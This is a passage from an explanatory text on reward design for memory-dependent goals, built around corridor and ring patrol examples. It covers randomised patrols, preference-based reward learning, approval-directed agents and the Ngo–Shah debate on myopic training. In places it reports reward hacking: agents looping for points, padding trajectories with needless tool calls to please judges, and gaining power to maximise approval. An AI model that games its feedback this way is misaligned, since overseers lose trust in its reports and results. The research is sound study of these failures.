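A guard that tosses a fair coin at every post does better. It goes to A on its first move with probability ½, and otherwise can't get there in time. The same is true of C. It can reach D by either route, but on its second move it continues to D only half the time. It therefore stops half of all attacks, whichever post the intruder chooses.

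| Guard at B | Chance of stopping an attack on A | On C | On D | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continues clockwise to C and D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Turns back to A and D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin at every post | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

No guard can improve on ½, even with unlimited memory. Two moves are too few to visit both A and C, so the chances of stopping an attack on A and on C can't add up to more than 1. A deterministic guard's worst case is 0, because the intruder can work out the guard's next two moves and attack a post the guard will miss.

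The guard has to toss the coin at every post. Suppose it tosses only at every second post and keeps the same direction at the others. If it chooses clockwise at B, it must continue from C to D, so the intruder is certain to succeed by attacking B when the guard reaches C.

### Why a Markov reward never requires chance

Some deterministic policy is always optimal under a Markov reward, by the theorem about memory, so acting at random can do no better. The same holds against any single intruder with a fixed plan. The guard would turn back if it knew that the intruder would attack A.

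The guard on the ring has a different objective, which is to maximise its chance of stopping the attack it is least likely to stop. That chance is a minimum over several expected values. Mixing two policies averages their results in each column of the table. Continuing clockwise scores 0 against an attack on A and 1 against an attack on C, and turning back does the reverse. An even mixture scores ½ against both, so the worst case rises from 0 to ½. The designer can't express this objective as one Markov reward, as Skalse and Abate's result on the worst of several returns would suggest. Training the guard against one simulated intruder doesn't solve this problem either, because another intruder may find the best response to the first easy to predict.

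Tossing a coin helps only if an attack takes two moves. If it takes one, a guard at B can't reach D in time. If it takes three, a clockwise guard stops every attack, while a coin-tossing guard still stops only half of those on the opposite post. If the intruder can also see which way the guard has just set off, each of these times increases by one move, so the coin helps only when an attack takes three.

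Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus (2014), in *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling*, find the same three cases on longer perimeters. In their example, four robots guard a 100-metre fence at a speed of 1 metre per second. The robots can visit each point at most once every 25 seconds, which they do by spacing themselves evenly and all moving in the same direction. But an intruder who needs only 20 seconds to get through can wait for a robot to pass and enter right behind it. The patrol that visits each point most often therefore gives no protection against an intruder who knows the route.

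In their solution, the robots turn round at random, all at the same time to stay evenly spaced. For each section of the fence between two robots, they calculate the chance of catching an intruder as a function of p, the probability of carrying straight on. They then choose the p that makes the smallest of these chances as large as possible. The calculation takes polynomial time, but it covers only robots that make each decision independently with the same probability.

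The best random policy sometimes favours one direction. In one case, the robots are 16 sections apart, an intruder needs 12 time steps, and the robots can go left or right without turning round. The best policy goes right with probability 0.707. With equal probabilities, the robots would stay too close to where they started and neglect the sections halfway between them.

### Assigning memory to a defender

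Memory can still matter against an intruder. In the corridor, suppose the intruder wants to attack L or R and can see which way the guard sets off. The guard's chance of stopping the attack, in the worst case, depends on how long it takes:

| Attack takes | Patrol from end to end | Coin toss at M |
|---|---|---|
| 3 moves | 0 | ½ |
| 4 moves | 1 | ½ |

The patrol returns to each end every four moves, so it stops every four-move attack but can't stop a three-move attack on the end it has just left. Kůr and colleagues use the four-move case to show how memory helps. The best memoryless guard lets half of the worst attacks through, but a guard with two memory values at the middle position stops all of them.

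It is hard to tell from a map how much memory a guard needs. In another of their examples, three targets surround a central room, and each move takes one time unit. If every attack takes 6 units, the guard can visit the targets in turn and needs three memory values in the centre. If, on the same map, attacks on one target take 4 units and attacks on the other two take 8, the guard has to return to that target after each visit to another. It then needs four memory values in the centre and two at that target.

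No fast method can guarantee a good answer for every map. Deciding whether a guard can prevent all damage is PSPACE-complete, so it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists think it is probably harder. *Strategy Synthesis in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (2015) proves that an algorithm can find a finite-memory strategy as close to optimal as the designer likes. But the exponent in the algorithm's running time grows with the square of the number of places, so the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

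Kůr and colleagues propose a practical method without such a guarantee. It starts with one memory value at each place, and standard software adjusts the guard's probabilities to reduce the damage from the worst attack. For every attack that does at least three quarters as much damage as the worst one, the method then finds which probabilities would have to rise or fall to reduce the damage. In the corridor, the guard at M would have to go left more often to stop an attack on L, but right more often to stop one on R. These changes conflict, so M gets a second memory value. The process repeats for as long as the protection improves.

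*Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games* reports tests of the method on more than 50 maps, with 200 runs of up to 180 seconds for each setting and a limit of 300 combinations of place and memory value. The tests compare the method with giving every place the same number of memory values, from one to eight, and with giving each place as many values as it has exits. An extended version from 2025 describes the maps in detail.

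In a two-floor office building, four memory values at every location would be enough for perfect protection, but no run that gave every location equal memory achieved it within the time limit. The automatic method and the exits rule both did. In a star-shaped map with four targets, the exits rule provided too little memory, while the automatic method consistently reached perfect protection. On random terrain with 33 locations, extra memory didn't help. The exits rule created so many combinations that the software failed to find good strategies, while the automatic method kept the memory small.

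The method did worse than the exits rule at an airport with 19 halls and 38 gates to guard. Damage there grows the longer an attack lasts, and the software was slow to converge on a good memoryless strategy, which the method requires to determine where to add memory.

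## Learning the goal from judgements of whole trajectories

All the remedies so far require someone to write the goal down, as a reward, a formula or a machine. Many people who couldn't do that could still watch a recording of a guard and tell whether it was patrolling. Users often have only this implicit understanding of a task. To make use of it, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed reward modelling in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. The designer learns a reward function from interaction with the user, then trains the agent on it by reinforcement learning.

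In its usual form, this method doesn't work for patrols, because the designer fits a Markov reward to the judgements. This is so even though the person judging watches a whole round and sees the order of the visits.

### From choices to a reward

The most common version, preference learning, asks the judge only for comparisons:

1. The designer records the agent and cuts the recordings into short clips of equal length.
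2. The judge watches two clips and picks the better one, or declares a tie.
3. The designer fits a reward function that makes the judge's choices as probable as possible.
4. The agent trains on the fitted reward. The designer can then record new clips and repeat the process.

Fitting a reward requires a rule that links rewards to choices. Most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, named after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assigns each clip a score S, and the probability that the judge prefers clip X to clip Y is

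P(X over Y) = e^S(X) / (e^S(X) + e^S(Y)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(S(X) − S(Y)))

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. It is 50 per cent when the scores are equal, and rises to 73 per cent for a clip that leads by 1 point, 88 per cent for 2 points and 98 per cent for 4 points. The model therefore allows for a judge who is sometimes inconsistent, mostly when the clips are close in quality.

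To fit the reward, a computer calculates the probability that the model gives to each choice the judge made, then adjusts the reward to reduce the average of −log(probability), known as the cross-entropy loss. A model that always predicts 50 per cent has a loss of log 2, about 0.69, and a model that predicts every choice with certainty has a loss of 0. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) calls the Bradley–Terry model a standard assumption in reinforcement learning from human feedback, though it also describes a method for judges who are perfectly consistent.

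The formula doesn't determine how to score a clip. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) explains that most researchers add up a Markov reward over the steps of the clip, giving every step the same weight. The judge saw the steps in order, but the sum loses that history because it depends only on how often each step occurred.

### Two clips with the same score

Suppose the judge compares two clips of the corridor robot, each eight moves long:

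- Clip X: L, M, R, M, L, M, R, M, L
- Clip Y: L, M, L, M, R, M, R, M, L

In X, the robot completes two rounds of the patrol. In Y, it returns to L before visiting R, and later visits R twice in a row. A judge who wants a patrol will prefer X.

But both clips contain the same moves, two each from L to M, M to L, M to R and R to M. Any Markov reward therefore gives both clips the same sum, so the model predicts that the judge will choose X half the time. More comparisons of X with Y won't improve the prediction.

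The corridor's two-state reward machine, which counts arrivals from the opposite end, scores X at 4 and Y at 2. With these scores the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the judge will choose X about 88 per cent of the time.

Some versions discount later rewards within a clip, as *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) does. With discounting, X and Y can have different scores, but X scores higher only if a trip from M to R and back is worth more than a trip from M to L and back. A third clip, L, M, R, M, R, M, L, M, L, contains the same moves, and X scores higher than this clip only if the trip to L is worth more, so no Markov reward can score the patrol, X, above both of the others.

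The fitted reward can also contradict the judge. Consider two more clips with the same start and end:

| Clip | Moves between L and M | Moves between M and R | Arrivals at the opposite end |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: L M R M L M R M L | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Y: L M L M R M R M L | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Mostly left: L M L M L M L M L | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly right: L M R M R M R M L | 2 | 6 | 2 |

Suppose the judge's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with the last column as the scores, and the designer compares X equally often with "mostly left" and "mostly right". The judge then prefers X to "mostly left" 98 per cent of the time and to "mostly right" 88 per cent of the time. Let d be how much more a Markov reward gives for a trip to R and back than for a trip to L and back. Without discounting, the sum for X is 2d higher than for "mostly left" but d lower than for "mostly right". Matching the judge's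 usual preference therefore requires a positive d in the first comparison and a negative d in the second.

The best compromise is a d of about 0.5. The fitted model predicts that the judge will prefer X to "mostly left" 73 per cent of the time, but to "mostly right" only 38 per cent. If the extra half point is for moving from M to R, a robot trained on this reward will shuttle between M and R forever, although the judge clearly preferred the patrol in both comparisons.

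Adding the mirror images of these comparisons, with clips that start and end at R, would bring d to zero. The reward would then no longer favour one end, but it still wouldn't favour the patrol.

### Learning a memory along with the reward

One remedy is to score features of the whole trajectory. *CRED* (2026) models the reward as a weighted sum of such features and learns the weights from a person's choices between pairs of trajectories. If one feature is the number of arrivals at the opposite end, the model can give X and Y different rewards. But the designer must already know that this feature matters, which is most of what she needed to know to write the reward machine.

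In *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022) train a model that learns what to remember. Their method uses a total score for each trajectory instead of a choice between two trajectories. If the judge gives X a 4 and Y a 2, a Markov reward can do no better than predict 3 for both.

The model is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent neural network, with a hidden state h as its memory. The reward for a step depends on the state, the action and h, and the model predicts the judge's score for a trajectory by summing these rewards. Training adjusts both the rewards and the rule for updating h until the sums match the judge's scores. In the version that worked best, the part that computes the reward also receives the current step directly, so h only has to record the past.

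Early and colleagues tested it on five simulated tasks. In four of them, the agent moves around a flat area and earns reward in a treasure zone, but the state contains only its position:

- Timer: the treasure costs the agent 1 point per step for the first 50 steps and earns it 1 point per step after that.
- Moving: the treasure zone moves from side to side.
- Key: the treasure is worth nothing until the agent has visited another zone to collect a key.
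- Charger: the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone, up to a limit, the more the treasure is worth.

In the fifth task, Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land, spend 50 steps on the pad, and then take off again and hover.

| Task | Error of the Markov model | Error of the best model with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | 130.8 | 0.6 |
| Moving | 22.2 | 5.3 |
| Key | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Charger | 7.8 | 0.1 |
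| Lunar Lander | 2.3 | 0.5 |

The numbers are average squared errors in the predicted total score. The Lunar Lander results use a different scale and include only the five best models of each type. The memory model in the table is the version that receives the current step directly. A simpler version did slightly better on Key and Lunar Lander.

The agent also receives h during training, so the reward and the policy use the same learned memory. Agents without memory did poorly even when they received the correct reward, like the corridor robot that sees only its position. On Timer and Lunar Lander, agents with the learned memory did better than agents that received the true hidden information. Early and colleagues suggest that the learned memory is easier for an agent to use.

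The main limitation is that a program produced all the scores. Early and colleagues simulated mistakes by swapping scores between trajectories. In nearly all the tests, they had to swap at least 30 per cent of the scores before the memory model became as inaccurate as the Markov model with perfect scores. People may make less random mistakes, and may find it harder to give a total score than to choose between two clips.

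Early and colleagues say that if people gave the scores, the hidden state could represent a fact about the world that the judge has noticed, such as whether the agent has the key. It could also represent a fact about the judge, such as her mood or a tendency to judge an episode by its most intense moment and its end. The model fits the scores equally well either way. If a judge overvalues endings, a guard trained on her scores may learn to patrol well only near the end of each recording. A designer who wants the judge's considered opinion would have to separate the memory that the task requires from the bias, and fitting the scores more closely doesn't do that.

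### Transformers that read the whole clip

Kim and colleagues use a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, to learn a history-based reward from choices between clips. The transformer computes a reward for each step from the clip up to that point, then uses the entire clip to give each step an importance weight. The clip's score is the weighted sum of the rewards, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the scores into probabilities as before. If every weight is 1 and each reward depends only on the current step, this is the usual model.

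The paper gives two reasons for the change. The judge watches each clip from beginning to end, so what happens early can affect how she rates what happens later. People are also highly sensitive to remarkable moments, so a model that weights every moment equally may describe their judgements badly.

In the experiments, the researchers themselves compared the clips, using between 100 and 1,000 pairs per dataset. They trained agents on existing recordings and repeated each experiment eight times. The table gives average scores, with agents trained on the benchmark's own reward for comparison:

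| Tasks | Benchmark's own reward | Markov reward | LSTM reward | Transformer reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a maze | 59 | 20 | 24 | 49 |
| Hopping and walking | 84 | 62 | 71 | 84 |
| Robot arm | 79 | 73 | 69 | 75 |

The arm's scores are success rates in per cent, and the others are relative to an expert's performance. The advantage is largest in the maze, where Kim and colleagues say that the robot's direction and critical events such as reaching the goal matter most. They also used 300 comparisons to teach a one-legged robot to do a double backflip, which an agent with a Markov reward failed to learn. The reward for this task has to depend on how many times the robot has already turned over.

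These results support history-based rewards, but memory alone can't explain them. The LSTM reward also depends on the past, yet it did little better than the Markov reward in the maze and worse with the arm. The choice of network and the importance weights must therefore matter too. In another comparison, a program chose the clip with the higher total of Markov rewards. The Markov and LSTM models did noticeably worse with human choices than with the program's, which suggests that summed rewards describe people's choices poorly.

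Two features of the method would matter for a patrol. The agent trains on the rewards without the importance weights, so anything the model encodes only in the weights doesn't affect it. The agents in the main experiments also had memoryless policies, which can't carry out the corridor patrol no matter how good the reward is.

### Judges with internal states

Kausik, Mutti and colleagues (2024), in *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF*, study how much data an agent needs when it can't observe its judge's internal states. In their example, a person reading a language model's answer may be amused during one part and frustrated during another, or may become more or less confident that the text is heading towards a coherent answer. Her satisfaction at each point depends on both the text and her internal state. Reward machines are a special case in which the internal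 state is the state of the machine.

They prove that any method that produces a memoryless policy, even one that changes over time, can fall short of the best policy by a fixed amount per episode, however long it learns. A method could instead treat the entire history as the state, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

Their own methods avoid part of this difficulty because the past affects only the judge and not the environment. In the corridor, a robot can learn where each move leads from nine combinations of position and move, rather than separately for each of the 59,049 histories of ten moves. The robot must still learn what the judge wants, and how hard this is depends on how complicated her internal states may be. These are theoretical guarantees, not results from experiments with people.

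Kausik and colleagues also consider feedback during a trajectory, using a combination lock as an example. If the lock has four dials with ten digits each, opening it may take 10,000 attempts when the only feedback is whether it opens, but 40 are enough if each dial clicks when the combination so far is correct. A learner can therefore need many more attempts when a judge rates only whole trajectories, even if those ratings describe the goal perfectly.

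### An automaton as the judge

In *RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from automaton feedback, a finite automaton replaces the human judge. It compares two trajectories by a score:

score = w₁ × (subgoals completed in the right order) − w₂ × (distance to the next subgoal)

The weight w₁ is much larger than w₂, so distance matters mainly when two trajectories have completed equally many subgoals. In the corridor, with the two ends as alternating subgoals, X completes four and Y completes two. The preferred trajectory must then have a higher total learned reward, by at least a set margin. This reward depends on the automaton's state as well as the agent's state and action, so it can distinguish X from Y.

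The agent never receives the score, which only has to put trajectories in the right order. Alinejad and colleagues argue that the designer therefore does not have to choose rewards for each transition of the automaton, where a poor choice can lead to unintended behaviour.

They tested the method in six simulated environments, including a warehouse where a robot must fetch a scanner, scan a zone, return the scanner, pick up an item and deliver it. Agents trained with the method generally learned at least as efficiently as those with a reward machine or a hand-written reward. Some of this advantage may come from the distance term, which gives the agent a signal of how close it is to the next subgoal. The reward-machine agents earned a point for each subgoal but got no such signal between subgoals.

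Alinejad and colleagues also tested the scores directly, using a variant that adds information from an agent trained in a simpler environment. Across 200 trajectories, the score had a correlation of 0.92 with the number of completed subgoals, but this isn't strong evidence because the score counts completed subgoals. In a better test, they stopped 200 trajectories partway and let an agent continue from each stopping point 50 times. The agent completed the task in 94 per cent of attempts after trajectories with above-average scores, and in 73 per cent after the others.

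The designer still has to supply the automaton, which Alinejad and colleagues acknowledge can be difficult for large environments. For the corridor, giving 1 point per crossing is simpler than training on comparisons. Alinejad and colleagues show that comparisons can teach a history-based goal if the learner has the right memory, but they don't show how well comparisons made by people would work.

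### Reward or regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, question a different part of the usual model. They argue that people judge how good the decisions in a clip are, and not just how much reward the clip contains. They measure this by regret, the amount by which each move reduces the best return still obtainable. In a deterministic world without discounting, a clip's regret is

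v\*(start) − [sum of rewards + v\*(end)]

and people should tend to prefer the clip with less regret. Suppose a vehicle loses 1 point per step until it reaches its destination. Two steps towards the destination and two steps away from it both cost 2 points, so the usual model predicts a tie. The regret model predicts that people will prefer the steps towards the destination.

To compare the models, Knox and colleagues had people judge clips of a delivery van on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and gained or lost small amounts on the way. Participants first learned these rules, with points expressed as dollars, and drove the van themselves. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who seemed not to understand the task, which left 1,812 choices from 50 people.

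The regret model had a loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving each actual choice a probability of about 57 per cent, and 0.62 to about 54 per cent. Regret therefore describes the choices better, but neither model predicts individual choices well. The rewards learned under both models led to nearly optimal driving when there was enough data, but those learned under the regret model did so more often when there was less.

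Knox and colleagues also prove that an unlimited number of choices based on regret is always enough to identify the optimal policies, whereas choices based on summed reward may not be. One reason is that adding a constant to the reward for every step changes the sums of two equally long clips by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which clip is chosen, but it can change which policy is optimal. If the van earned 1 point per step instead of losing 1, for example, it might do best never to arrive.

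The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely in fields they don't know well. It is also harder to fit, because the best obtainable return depends on the reward the computer is trying to learn. Knox and colleagues approximate this return from a set of policies prepared in advance.

Regret alone doesn't solve the corridor problem. If the state is only the robot's position, the regret of a move depends only on the position and the move, so X and Y again have the same total regret. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that, in a deterministic world, the two models coincide for full trajectories with the same start and end.

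The situation changes if the state includes the last end touched and the reward comes from the two-state machine. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best return from M after touching L is 1/0.19, or about 5.26. If the robot turns back to L, it needs two moves to reach M again without earning a reward, so the best return is 0.81 × 5.26, or about 4.26. The mistake therefore lowers the best return by exactly 1 point. Y contains two such mistakes and X contains none, so the regret model also predicts that the judge will choose X 88 per cent of the time.

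The two models still make different predictions for shorter clips. If one clip shows the robot stepping from L to M and another shows it standing at L, neither contains a reward, so the usual model predicts a tie. Standing still has a regret of about 0.47, so the regret model predicts that the judge will prefer the step 62 per cent of the time. A designer who uses short clips therefore has to decide separately what history the reward can depend on and whether to model the judge as responding to reward or to regret. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives summed reward and regret as examples of how to model preferences.

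### When the state is the whole text

For a language model, the state is usually the whole text so far, and each action adds a token, which is a word or part of a word. A reward that depends on the full answer is then formally a Markov reward, because the state already contains the history. If the corridor robot wrote down its positions, X and Y would be different texts, and a reward model could score them 4 and 2.

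Knox and colleagues point out that in the best-known applications to language models, each clip is only one step long. The whole answer counts as a single action, so there is no sum over steps that could discard their order.

The history still makes learning harder in practice. An agent in the corridor returns to M repeatedly and can learn from each visit what to do there. But a state that contains the whole text almost never occurs twice, so a language model has to generalise from similar texts.

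A single score for a long answer also doesn't show which part was good or bad. A score of 2 for clip Y doesn't show that its second and sixth moves were the mistakes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* notes that this problem, known as credit assignment, is harder with full trajectories than with short segments. But cutting a trajectory into segments can remove the history that the judge needs. From a segment that starts at M and goes to R, she can't tell whether the robot should have gone to L. Another solution is to rate each action separately while showing the judge what came before.

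Finally, the text may be too long for the reward model to process in full. If the model could process only the last four positions, its input would be M, R, M, L for both X and Y, and it would again be unable to distinguish them.

### Reward models for agents

These difficulties are greater for language model agents, which search, call tools and respond to new requests over many steps. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark that tests how well models judge these agents' trajectories. Each item gives the model a task, the available tools and two complete trajectories, and the model must pick the better one. The 1,171 pairs cover planning, recovering from errors, refusing unsafe requests, and recognising when the tools are irrelevant or unavailable.

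About 70 per cent of the trajectories are ordinary attempts by language models. The others contain deliberate faults, such as a dropped constraint or an invented tool result. A panel of three language models scored the trajectories, and a further check removed pairs where the preference was unclear. Two people also compared 291 of the pairs. Their agreement with each other ranged from 0.71 to 0.86, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. These figures don't measure how well they agreed with the panel's labels.

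The best model, Qwen-Plus, averaged 70 per cent, where guessing would give 50. A specialised reward model that scores each trajectory separately averaged 69 per cent. No model was best at everything. GPT-5 was the most accurate on unsafe requests, at 85 per cent, but scored only 46 per cent on the hardest multi-turn planning tasks. There were only 73 pairs of that kind, so this result isn't clearly different from guessing. The comparison included models as recent as GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, and later ones may do better.

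Accuracy was fairly stable for inputs below about 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several models did worse than guessing. The drop was steepest for models that read both trajectories at once, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the doubled length. No single trajectory in the benchmark reaches 32,000 tokens, so the longest inputs must be pairs of long trajectories, which are probably few. The evidence that long inputs cause problems is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular cut-off.

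Some of the errors concern history directly. When a user changed a request partway through, weaker judges often preferred the agent that completed the original plan. Each of that agent's steps may look competent, and they are wrong only because the user changed the request. Judges also often failed to penalise an unsafe action at the end of a long series of helpful ones, and gave credit for repeating a failed tool call unchanged.

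The state contained everything needed to avoid these errors, so making the reward formally Markov didn't ensure that the judge used the history correctly. Such errors matter more if an agent trains on the judgements. Wang and colleagues found that judges often preferred agents that made unnecessary tool calls over agents that answered directly. They warn that an agent could exploit this preference by adding irrelevant calls to its trajectories, much as the agent in the boat race exploited its reward.

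## Judging each action in the light of what came before

A judge watching the corridor robot can rate each action as it happens, without waiting for the end of a clip. When the robot reaches M, she remembers which end it touched last, so she can tell which way it should go. Her rating of a single action, given the situation and what came before it, is called approval feedback. It also shows which moves were mistakes, which a single score for clip Y could not do.

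### The approval-directed agent

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an agent that chooses its actions using only such ratings. Before each action, it estimates how highly an overseer would rate each option after considering it at length, then takes the option with the highest estimate. It doesn't add up ratings over time.

For the corridor, the judge might give these ratings:

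| Position | Last end touched | Stay | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | L | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| M | L | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| R | R | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| M | R | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A robot patrols from the first step if it always takes the move the judge rates highest. The judge doesn't have to define a patrol, and she can respond to events that nobody planned for. If the door between C and D on the ring jams, she can see the robot pushing against it and approve of turning back. A fixed reward for choosing clockwise moves would keep rewarding the robot for pushing.

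Christiano expected such agents to fail gracefully. If the overseer rates carelessly, the agent acts carelessly, but it doesn't pursue a wrong goal with all its ability. The drawback is that the agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer. A chess program of this kind plays the moves its overseer thinks are good, which may not be the best ones.

The ratings also have to reflect how much is at stake. In one of Christiano's examples, the agent thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives. If the overseer instead rates an unnecessary detour 0.995, because it wastes only a little time, the detour's expected rating is just over 0.995, so the agent takes it.

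### Asking the judge or learning from her

If the judge is present at run time, the robot can ask her at every step and needs no memory of its own. This is consistent with the theorem about memory because her memory is part of the system, so the robot and judge together carry out a finite-memory policy.

More often, the judge rates actions only during training, and the robot later acts alone. It then needs its own memory of where it has been. Suppose it sees only its current position and picks the action with the best average recent rating there. If it habitually goes right at M, it shuttles between M and R, so it always arrives at M from R and the judge approves of going left. After enough of these ratings, the robot switches to going left at M and shuttles between L and M. The judge now approves of going right at M. The robot crosses the corridor only when its habit changes, so once the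 judge leaves, it stays in one half.

If the robot's input includes which end it touched last, the ratings no longer conflict. The robot can learn the whole patrol once the judge has rated each move in the four situations in the table. A designer could also train a model to predict the judge's ratings and let the robot use its predictions, but the model would need the same information about the past.

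### Ratings misread as rewards

Standard reinforcement learning software expects rewards, and using the ratings as rewards changes their meaning. A judge who approves of a step has already considered where it leads, so an algorithm that adds up later ratings counts the future twice. This is harmless with the ratings in the table, because the patrol earns the highest possible rating at every step, but people rarely rate so consistently.

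Suppose the robot only has to walk from L to R, and the task ends when it arrives. An encouraging judge gives 1 for every step towards R, 0 for standing still and −0.5 for a step back. A robot that goes straight to R collects 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. One that paces between L and M for ever collects

(1 − 0.9 × 0.5) / (1 − 0.81)

or about 2.9. The far-sighted robot therefore never arrives. To prevent this, the judge would have to penalise a step back by more than 0.71. A robot with a discount factor of 0 looks only at the next rating, goes right in both cells and finishes the task.

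Bradley Knox and Peter Stone designed their TAMER system in this short-sighted way. It learns to predict how a human trainer will rate each action and picks the action with the highest predicted rating. In a 2012 study of tasks that end at a goal, they found that agents giving more weight to future ratings did worse. Trainers tended to praise more than they criticised, so a far-sighted agent could loop to keep collecting praise and never reach the goal.

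Knox and Stone later found that far-sighted learning can work if the task doesn't end. Suppose the robot in the corridor restarts at L as soon as it reaches R. Walking straight across now earns 1 at every step, for a return of 10, while the loop still earns only 2.9. Far-sighted learning is useful because an agent that has learned which places are valuable can find another route when the usual one is blocked, unlike an agent that has learned only which step to take in each place.

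A judge can create the same problem by rewarding things that are useful only as steps to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues that reward functions often mix people's final goals with their beliefs about how to reach them. In its simple example, even a slight mixture makes the agent do very badly at what people wanted.

In the corridor, for example, the robot is at M and earns 1 for reaching R, which ends the task. M is on the way to R, so the designer adds a small reward c for each step the robot spends there. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting at M for ever earns c/(1 − 0.9), or 10c, so the robot never leaves if c is more than 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.99, later rewards count for more, so even a c just above 0.01 keeps the robot at M.

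### Ratings that change as the agent improves

TAMER treats a rating as a fixed property of an action in a situation. James MacGlashan and colleagues found in 2017 that people's feedback also depends on how the agent has been behaving. People training a virtual dog rated the same performance more favourably when the dog had previously done worse than when it had done better.

Such ratings resemble an advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. We can calculate advantages in the corridor using its two-state reward machine. A robot that flips a coin at M has an expected return of about 2.63 from there. If it has just touched L, its expected return is 3.13 if it goes right this time and 2.13 if it goes left. A robot that patrols and has just touched L has an expected return of 5.26 from M, which is also its return if it goes right, and 4.26 if it goes left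 this time.

| Move at M after touching L | Advantage for the coin-flipping robot | Advantage for the patrolling robot |
|---|---|---|
| Right | +0.5 | 0 |
| Left | −0.5 | −1 |

A judge who remembers the robot's progress as well as its route stops praising the correct move as the robot improves, and rates the same mistake more harshly. A learner that treats each rating as a measure of how good the action is may conclude that the correct move is no longer a good idea. MacGlashan and colleagues' algorithm, COACH, instead uses each rating to make the rated action more or less likely, so a rating of 0 leaves a good habit unchanged.

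### Whether approval is a reward in disguise

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2020 that every approval function has an equivalent reward. If A(s,a) is the approval for action a in state s, the reward is

R(s,a,s′) = A(s,a) − γ × (the highest approval available in s′)

The subtraction removes exactly what a far-sighted agent would add by looking ahead. That agent's best return after taking a in s is therefore A(s,a), so it prefers the same actions as a short-sighted agent that maximises approval directly.

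With the corridor ratings and γ = 0.9, each correct move earns a reward of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and each wrong move earns 0 − 0.9 = −0.9. The patrol has a return of 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. A wrong move at time t lowers the return by 0.9ᵗ, so the patrol is strictly optimal.

But this works only because the table has two rows for M. If the reward depends only on the robot's position, the formula has no single value for going right at M, since the judge approves of it on some visits and disapproves on others. Averaging the two values makes left and right tie, and no other Markov reward on positions makes the corridor patrol strictly optimal either.

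Ngo's claim is therefore correct if the state includes whatever the judge remembers and the reward can depend on the action. On the ring, the formula turns approval of clockwise moves into a valid reward for moves, but no reward defined only on the four posts can replace it.

Even then, the equivalence covers only which actions are best. It does not establish how easily an agent can learn from each signal or what happens when the judge makes mistakes.

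### The dispute over myopic training

Training is myopic if the agent learns to maximise only the feedback on its next action. Ngo argued that myopic training has a serious drawback and no clear safety benefit. Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, defended it.

The drawback is that the judge has to predict the consequences of each action. If an agent sends an email, ordinary reinforcement learning can wait for the reply before giving a high or low reward. With a myopic agent, the judge has to rate the email when it is sent. Training the Go program AlphaGo this way would have required a judge who understood the merits of each move, whereas ordinary training only requires recognising a win.

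Shah answered that someone has to predict long-term effects anyway, because nobody can wait a hundred years to give feedback on one action. The judge could also watch a whole trajectory and then rate every action in it. Ngo agreed that this would reduce the difficulty, but objected that it gives up the protection. If a series of actions misleads the judge about the final result, she will approve of all of them.

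They agreed that myopic training need not produce an agent that thinks only one step ahead. An agent may plan far into the future because this helps it predict which action the judge will rate highly. Shah's argument for myopic training was that a small error in a reward can make a disastrous plan optimal, whereas a small error in approval probably won't, because the judge would have to approve of the steps leading to the disaster. For example, someone rating the moves of a racing boat wouldn't approve when it started going in circles to collect points.

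Ngo replied with the example of a judge who approves of whatever she expects to produce more berries. Gaining power helps with collecting berries, so the agent would learn to gain power, just as it would if it were rewarded for berries. Shah thought the judge would disapprove once she saw what the agent was doing. Ngo didn't see this as an advantage over rewards, since someone who gives rewards can also penalise what she notices.

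Shah and Ngo disagreed mainly about whether people can rate actions without predicting their consequences. Shah thought they can, because people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb. He also expected AI systems to help the judge, making her more capable than the agent. Ngo thought agents capable of finding new strategies would need ratings based on outcomes.

The corridor example supports Shah's view, since the judge can use a simple rule to approve "right" after L. Reversing the robot's direction at M immediately looks wrong to the judge, who doesn't need to predict what would follow. But a patrol is an easy case, because people already know what each step should be. Ngo's objection is much stronger for tasks such as Go, where nobody would have thought of the best steps.

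### MONA

Shah was later the senior author of an experimental study of this approach. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, present a method called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The agent learns to choose each action so as to maximise

immediate reward + approval

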